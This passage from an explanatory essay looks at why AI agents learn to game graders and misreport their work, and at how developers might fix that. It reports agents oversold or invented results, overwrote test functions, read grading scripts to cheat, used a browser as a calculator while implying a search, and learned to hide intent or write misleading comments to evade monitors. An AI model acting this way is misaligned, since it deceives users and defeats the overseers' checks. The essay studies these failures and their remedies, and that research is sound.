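The researchers also found a link between this sensitivity and reward hacking. They applied the same method to gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and to a version of it trained to cheat its tests. On one style question, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Training that rewards cheating therefore seems to make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes graders want,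 though the size of the effect varies greatly.

This comparison of an early checkpoint with a late one is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can contribute to dishonesty in a large model. But the difference reflects everything that happened between the two checkpoints, so it doesn't show which environments were responsible or whether any of them rewarded a false report.

### Calculator hacking

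*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a new deceptive habit in a released model. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". A user could reasonably believe that the answer rested on a search when the model had only done arithmetic.

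The researchers later checked whether they could have caught calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. They took conversations that users had with the previous model, deleted the last reply and had GPT-5.1 write a new one. An automated audit of the new replies would have revealed the behaviour. Since the conversations came from users of the previous model, a change in what users were asking can't explain the behaviour, which points to something in the new model or the software around it.

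A flawed environment could easily produce such a habit. If a grader gave credit for using the browser without checking what the model did with it, adding two numbers in the browser would earn the same reward as a real search. Training would then favour whichever was easier. The timing and the audit are consistent with this explanation, but they don't identify the cause.

The habit also depended on the setting. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate after release was 35.2, about twenty times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to different conversations. Even if training creates a habit, the tools and software can largely determine how often users see it.

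Overall misbehaviour rates often varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each release, which may account for some of the variation. An outsider who saw false claims become more common after a new release could therefore easily blame the new model's training when the cause was a change in its prompt.

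### Grading work that is hard to check

Greenblatt thinks the problems he saw in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come mainly from how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He infers this from the pattern of the problems. For instance, he guesses that training had rewarded agents for skipping parts of a task where a failure would be obvious, without saying so. The agents also avoided testing whether a whole program worked and preferred small tests that were sure to pass. He suspects they learned to avoid seeing tests fail because failures had coincided with low rewards in training.

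In many of his examples, though, he isn't sure whether the model was misbehaving or had made a mistake that a more capable model would avoid. He doubts that perfect rewards in the current environments would necessarily remove the whole problem, because the structure of some environments may reward the appearance of success.

A comparison between developers gives his view a little support. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversells its work less but is also less competent at loosely specified tasks. He speculates that Anthropic's models were trained more on tasks that are difficult to grade, which would explain both differences. But the comparison is second-hand, and the two products differ in their prompts and tools as well as their training.

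Inability is an unlikely explanation for the omissions, since Greenblatt's agents readily admitted them when he asked. But their answers don't show whether they had learned to leave out bad news or left it out because the prompt didn't tell them to report it.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate these causes, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same tool-using tasks, some of which contain broken tools. The grader for the first copy would read only the final message and reward any claim of success. The grader for the second would check the log and reward accurate reports, including reports of failure.

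The developer would then test both copies on new tasks. Half of the tools would report their failures and half would hide them, and half of the prompts would include a status line like that of Sethi and colleagues. After each run, the developer would ask the model directly what the tool had returned, to check whether it could recognise the failure.

| Main cause | What the test should show |
|---|---|
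| Rewarded habit | The first copy makes more false claims, even when the tool openly reports its failure |
| Incomplete prompt | Both copies make false claims about equally often, and the status line stops most of them |
| Hidden tool failure | Both copies make false claims about equally often, but rarely when the tool reports an error |
| Inability | Both copies make false claims about equally often, and neither can say what went wrong when asked |

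Real results would probably be mixed. For example, the first copy might make more false claims only when the tool hides its failure and the prompt has no status line. That would mean that training created the habit, while the prompt and the tool determined when it appeared.

Bottman and Oblomkov varied the reward for a bluff in small models, but their tasks had no tools that could fail. A developer could get part of the answer without new training by running the tool-failure questions on early and late checkpoints like those from the o3 run. If the late checkpoint made more false claims after an open error, with the same prompt and tools, the increase would have to come from something that changed during training. Teaching each checkpoint opposite beliefs about the grader would then show whether the false claims depended on the expected reward. Developers rarely share checkpoints, so outside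 researchers can't do this for most commercial models, but they could run the full experiment on a small open model.

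## Can better environments remove the pressure?

There are two views on how far developers can remove the pressure to deceive. One is that false claims come from flaws a careful developer can repair, such as tests the agent can edit, wrong answer keys, and graders that accept the agent's claims without checking them. The other is that repairs work where an easy and reliable check exists, but some pressure remains wherever a model can produce convincing work more easily than anyone can check it.

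The evidence that training matters doesn't settle which view is right. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was made by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model exploited flaws in its tasks 32–170% more often. On average, the rate rose by 301% on coding tasks and 43% on others, perhaps because much of the training involved code. In one task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article, but the file was empty. It read the grading script, saw that the script checked only the format, and invented a summary. Better environments might have prevented such habits, but the comparison doesn't show whether the original graders were carelessly designed or the work was hard to grade.

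### Moving the answers out of reach

The simplest repairs stop the agent from finding the answer or tampering with the grader. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that most reward hacking in its benchmarks relied on the public web and the history of the code repository. It now deletes that history before the agent starts, restores it for scoring, and blocks network access except to a list of software package sites. *Maco-RL* describes similar repairs to its training environments.

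*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long coding tasks, also guards its grading against cheating. When a task asks for faster code, the grader generates new inputs at grading time and uses different ones for correctness and speed, so a function can't pass by storing outputs from the first check. The reward is zero if fewer tests run than expected. When a task asks for a software upgrade, the grader queries the running program for its version, because an agent could edit the number in a configuration file. Similarly, the refund grader could query the payment system instead of reading a field that the agent filled in.

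Some programs can be checked more thoroughly than tests allow through formal verification, in which a programmer states precisely what the code must do and a tool checks a proof that it does so for every permitted input. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward based on how much of the proof the tool accepted, plus hidden checks taken from a reference proof. The share of new tasks with a verified solution rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on another. When the agent also had to repair the real repository, the share of issues it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, according to tests it couldn't see. A proof shows only that the code meets the written specification, so somebody still has to make sure that the specification matches what the user wanted.

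Auditing the tasks is slower, but a developer does it only once per task, whereas grading is repeated on every attempt. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of at least 828 individual reviews. Reviewing many thousands of training tasks this way would be expensive, though a developer could start with those that the model rarely solves.

### Strict checks on a few attempts

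Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers can't, in general, detect cheating from the training data without further checks. Suppose a grader accepts sixteen messages, each saying that a refund was sent. In one case, all sixteen refunds went out, and in another, only eight did. The prompts, messages, rewards and model updates are identical in both cases, so no program that uses only this record can tell them apart. Nor can such a program reliably discourage the false messages without sometimes discouraging true ones.

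The proof assumes that no information outside the record distinguishes good answers from bad ones. In practice, a programmer who sees that an agent has replaced the tests with a print statement knows that it cheated. Audits, which check accepted answers more strictly, also provide such information. Moya and colleagues showed that a correction based on audits can reduce cheating and increase correct answers if it outweighs the pressure from the original reward.

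In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues asked how few audits are enough. One of their environments uses LeetCode programming problems and a flawed grader that lets an answer supply its own test function. An answer earns 3.5 for passing, 0.5 for failing, and −2.5 if an audit exposes it as a cheat.

If audits catch each cheat with probability q, cheating earns 3.5 − 6q on average, which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure until q reaches one half. Randomly auditing a third of the passing answers therefore shouldn't be enough to stop cheating. Under these audits, cheating rose from about a quarter of answers to 36–56%, depending on the run and on whether the audits covered whole groups or single answers.

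Li and colleagues succeeded with the same budget rule by first auditing the groups with the fewest passing answers. GRPO rewards a cheat most when few others in its group pass. When GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in a group of sixteen answers, a cheat that is the only passing answer has an advantage of 3.75, compared with 0.25 for a cheat that is one of fifteen passing answers. With targeted audits, cheating nearly disappeared within about ten steps in all three runs. Targeted auditing also used about half as many audits as random selection, because the budget was a share of passing answers and fewer answers passed once cheating stopped.

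The penalty mattered as much as the targeting. When a caught cheat earned the same 0.5 as an honest failure, 1–21% of answers were still cheats at the end of three runs, even though every passing answer was audited. If a group contains only cheats and failures, this scoring gives every answer 0.5, so the model learns nothing from that group. The database check in the refund example has the same weakness.

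The audits also had to cover enough answers. Auditing 20% of passing answers suppressed cheating in two runs, but auditing 10% left it at 40% and 45%. With a much heavier penalty, auditing 10% worked for about 15 steps, but cheating then returned and reached about 45% as training continued. In a single run, auditing 10% did work with a correction that amplified the effect of each audit.

These experiments used models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, trained for 40 steps. The strict check also took few resources to run, and Li and colleagues treated it as reliable. They expect a strict check with blind spots to push the model towards those blind spots.

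### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompting

*Steering RL Training* compares several ways to handle the same LeetCode loophole. Before training, Qwen3 4B tried to exploit it in 0.09% of answers. After 200 training steps without a safeguard, it cheated on 79% of test problems. In another 14% of answers, it replaced the test function even though its solution was correct.

Two of the remedies, the penalty and screening, need a monitor to flag answers that look like cheating. The penalty subtracts reward from flagged answers, while screening removes them from the update so that the model learns nothing from them. The researchers tried several monitors, three of which are shown in the table, with three training runs for each combination.

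| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem's real tests | 100% | About 0% of answers cheated | 0.9% of answers cheated |
| Probe reading the model's activations | About 80% (penalty runs) | 0% of answers cheated | One of three runs learned to cheat |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | About 50% | No run above 20% cheating | Two of three runs learned to cheat |

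Screening with perfect labels still let cheating gradually increase, because correct answers that also replaced the test function stayed in the training data and reinforced the behavior. Penalties suppressed cheating better than screening, but at equal monitor accuracy they reduced coding ability by about 2.3 percentage points more, because an inaccurate monitor also penalizes honest code. With the real tests as the monitor, both methods produced models that coded better than those trained in an environment without the loophole, a result the researchers couldn't explain.

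A fairly accurate monitor can still fail if the penalty is too small. In one run, the monitor was right 90% of the time and the penalty cancelled the 3.0 reward for passing. A caught cheat still earned 0.5 for formatting, while an uncaught one earned 3.5. Cheating therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for most wrong answers, and the cheating spread. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4.0 would lower the average to −0.10, but wrongly flagged answers would also lose more reward.

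These repairs cost little at this scale. A run took about three hours on four high-end graphics processors. With the probe, it took about three and a half hours on five and cost roughly $60. Commercial training runs are much larger, and even in these experiments, cost and time limits led the researchers to use a small judge model that saw each answer only once.

Inoculation prompting, which needs no monitor, uses a training prompt that tells the model to cheat or says that cheating is acceptable. The developer removes this prompt after training. The model is meant to link the cheating to the instruction, and so cheat less without it. One prompt told the model to "try to exploit any loopholes that you might see". Results varied widely between runs. Some models rarely cheated after training, while others cheated almost as much as models trained without the method. The prompt that reduced cheating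 the most also reduced coding ability the most.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting limits how far reward hacking spreads into other kinds of misbehaviour. This is a different benefit, and the two results are compatible. However, Ryan Greenblatt writes in his essay for Redwood Research that inoculation prompting and similar techniques haven't overcome the overselling he sees in practice.

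Wu and Tang used pairs of ordinary sentences to find a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to taking shortcuts, then reduced the reward of answers that scored high on it. The cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9% in one of the two models and from 78.9% to 15.1% in the other, and both solved more problems honestly. A direction for deception tracked the cheating less closely, which suggests that a monitor built to detect lying could miss some cheating, even when the cheating produces a false impression of success.

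### When the model gets around the monitor

Penalising what a monitor flags also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. In *Steering RL Training*, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over the runs where the model learned to cheat, and changed little in the others. In one run, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. Once the judge was screening out nearly every answer, the few cheats it missed made up most of what the model learned from.

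In a run with a probe, the later answers and the cheats that the probe missed contained more comments that misdescribed the code. If training favoured those comments because they helped cheats to pass, adding the probe had created a new reason to make false statements. The researchers call this explanation speculative, and they found the pattern by having another model compare the answers. The probe may also have become less accurate because training on cheats changed how the model represents them, without any pressure to fool the probe.

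An earlier OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found a similar problem when monitoring models' written reasoning. For two kinds of hack, a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only actions and outputs. But heavy training against the monitor taught the model to hide its intent while still cheating. Developers therefore have some reason to keep their best monitor out of the reward and use it only to decide which environments need repair, although they then lose its direct effect on training.

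### Work that nobody can check cheaply

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that reliably checking a coding agent's solution is now harder than producing one. It also argues that any fixed grader eventually stops giving useful guidance as the model improves, so developers would have to keep improving the grader along with the model.

Code can at least be run. A conceptual argument can't. Suppose a user asks for an essay on whether a language model can deceive, and the model writes:

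1. To deceive is to say something false while knowing the truth.
2. A probe shows that the model's activations contain the truth, so the model knows it.
3. The model says something false, so it deceives.

Each step looks reasonable, but "knowing" in the first step means using the information when speaking, and in the second it means only that the information is somewhere in the activations. The essay adds ten references and ends, "I have considered the main objections, and none succeeds."

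No program can test this essay. An answer key wouldn't help, since philosophers disagree about the conclusion and a sound essay could reach either answer. No later event will show whether the conclusion is right, whereas a claim that a television has 8K resolution can be checked once the box is opened. A rubric can check whether the essay mentions both the traditional and functional accounts, and this essay could pass that check.

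A careful philosopher might take three hours to find the flaw in an essay. At that rate, auditing every attempt in a run with as many as DeepSeek's would take about 16 million hours, or 8,000 working years. Auditing a fifth of them, the smallest share at which Li and colleagues' basic method worked, would take 1,600 working years. A run of 10,000 essays would be more realistic, and auditing a fifth of those would take about three working years, which a large company could afford. The harder problem is that the method assumes reliable audits, and two careful philosophers may disagree about whether something is a flaw.

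If the grader prefers confident essays, as Advani's judges preferred confident closing messages, training favours the false closing sentence. Rewarding confessions or honest exits would help only if the grader could tell genuine admissions from routine ones. Otherwise, a model could learn to attach the same modest caveat to every essay.

Greenblatt reports that agents seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks, and that their output often reads like bluffing. He expects this to have partly different causes from the overselling he sees elsewhere. A model that has never received a useful reward for careful argument might simply be bad at it.

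### Can better checking close the gap?

Developers could make hard work easier to check by breaking it into parts, having models argue with one another, or giving the checker an AI assistant.

Decomposition means splitting a task into parts small enough to check. It works well for a review of 200 files, because a program can confirm from the log whether the agent opened each one. The essay is less suited to it, because each step passes on its own and the flaw lies in how two of them fit together. Code has the same problem, as when Zhao and colleagues' agents wrote features that worked separately but failed together.

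Greenblatt used a planning agent to split the work into smaller tasks, review the results and add a new task for anything missing. Together with checklists and separate reviewers, this mostly kept agents from stopping early. But it made the work slower and more bloated, and the agents' accounts of their work still misled some reviewers.

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides who is right. The judge only has to recognise a flaw, not find it. If the opponent quoted the two uses of "know" in the essay, a reader who had missed the difference might see it at once. But training would reward the opponent for winning, so it would also reward objections that only sound good, and the judge would have to tell them from valid ones. Greenblatt's reviewers were easy to persuade, but they weren't trained opponents and nobody argued the other side, so his experience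 is stronger evidence against unaided AI review than against debate.

AI-assisted checking has the best results, on coding tasks where cheating is easy to define. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a preprint from the company Cygnux Labs, tested three Claude 5.5 models on ImpossibleBench's altered programming problems, where any pass is a cheat. Sonnet passed 21.7% of them, always by writing a special case for the altered test, while Opus passed 2.8% and Haiku 1.7%. In one set of runs, an AI judge that read the full record caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules caught 27. The judge also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes.

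These cheats were easy to detect, however. The judge also caught all 55 when it read only the agents' final reports, because every agent that was asked for a report admitted the special case. When not asked for a report, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) likewise found that AI judges were highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking, where a person who read the code would also be sure, and that held-out tests added little.

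Checks can also deter cheating. When Ghosh told Sonnet that an AI reviewer would read its transcript, cheating on 60 of the problems fell from 22 cases to 8. An instruction not to write special cases for tests cut it to 1. But these results come from a model that had already been trained, and a model trained with such notices might learn what each reviewer misses.

AI systems can also write the graders. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that helps a coding agent do this. Its graders err mainly by rejecting correct work, which is usually safer than accepting bad work. If a grader accepts 70% of correct solutions and 2% of bluffs, a model that solves half its tasks and admits failure on the rest earns an average reward of 0.35, compared with 0.02 for bluffing. But on a task the model solves only 2% of the time, honest work earns 0.014, which is less than bluffing earns. Strict graders therefore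 help least on the hardest tasks, which developers value most for training.

### Two forecasts

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that the pressure to deceive comes mostly from the environments, even though developers have been repairing their graders. It therefore bets that a small team with a sample of a company's environments could find the cause within a month or two, and suggests that a week might conceivably be enough. The team would need to read the graders' code and the models' reasoning, but wouldn't need a breakthrough in understanding models' internals.

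In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70% that within a year the problems he describes would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main limits on the models' usefulness, and about 45% that they would almost completely disappear. Both estimates are for tasks as hard, relative to the models' abilities, as those he was setting at the time. He thinks similar misalignment will very likely persist on work that is very difficult to check, where experts often disagree, programs can't help and checking may not be much easier than doing the work. He also expects it to persist, though with less confidence, on work where a quick review by an expert with AI help isn't enough.

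His reasoning is partly commercial. Customers notice when an agent stops early or leaves tests failing, so companies have a reason to fix those problems, but fewer customers will notice a weak argument that reads well.

Both forecasts could come true. If the cause is missing simulated users or wrong answer keys, a developer can repair it. The essay also lists judges that reward work for looking good as a likely cause. If they are the cause, the team would win its bet but still have no better judge for the essay on deception. Finding the cause is therefore easier than removing it. I put more weight on Greenblatt's distinction between work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check than on either of his percentages, which rest on his own experience with two models.

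Greenblatt's prediction about hard-to-check work is hard to test because somebody has to judge whether the work was good. Researchers could partly test it by planting known flaws, as Smyth and colleagues did in their file reviews, and counting how often agents claim to have checked everything. A more direct test would use a model trained only on rewards that a program can truly verify. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* expresses a wish for companies to offer such a model. If it oversold its conceptual work much less than an ordinary model of similar ability, that would suggest that the graders of hard-to-check tasks are the main source of the overselling.
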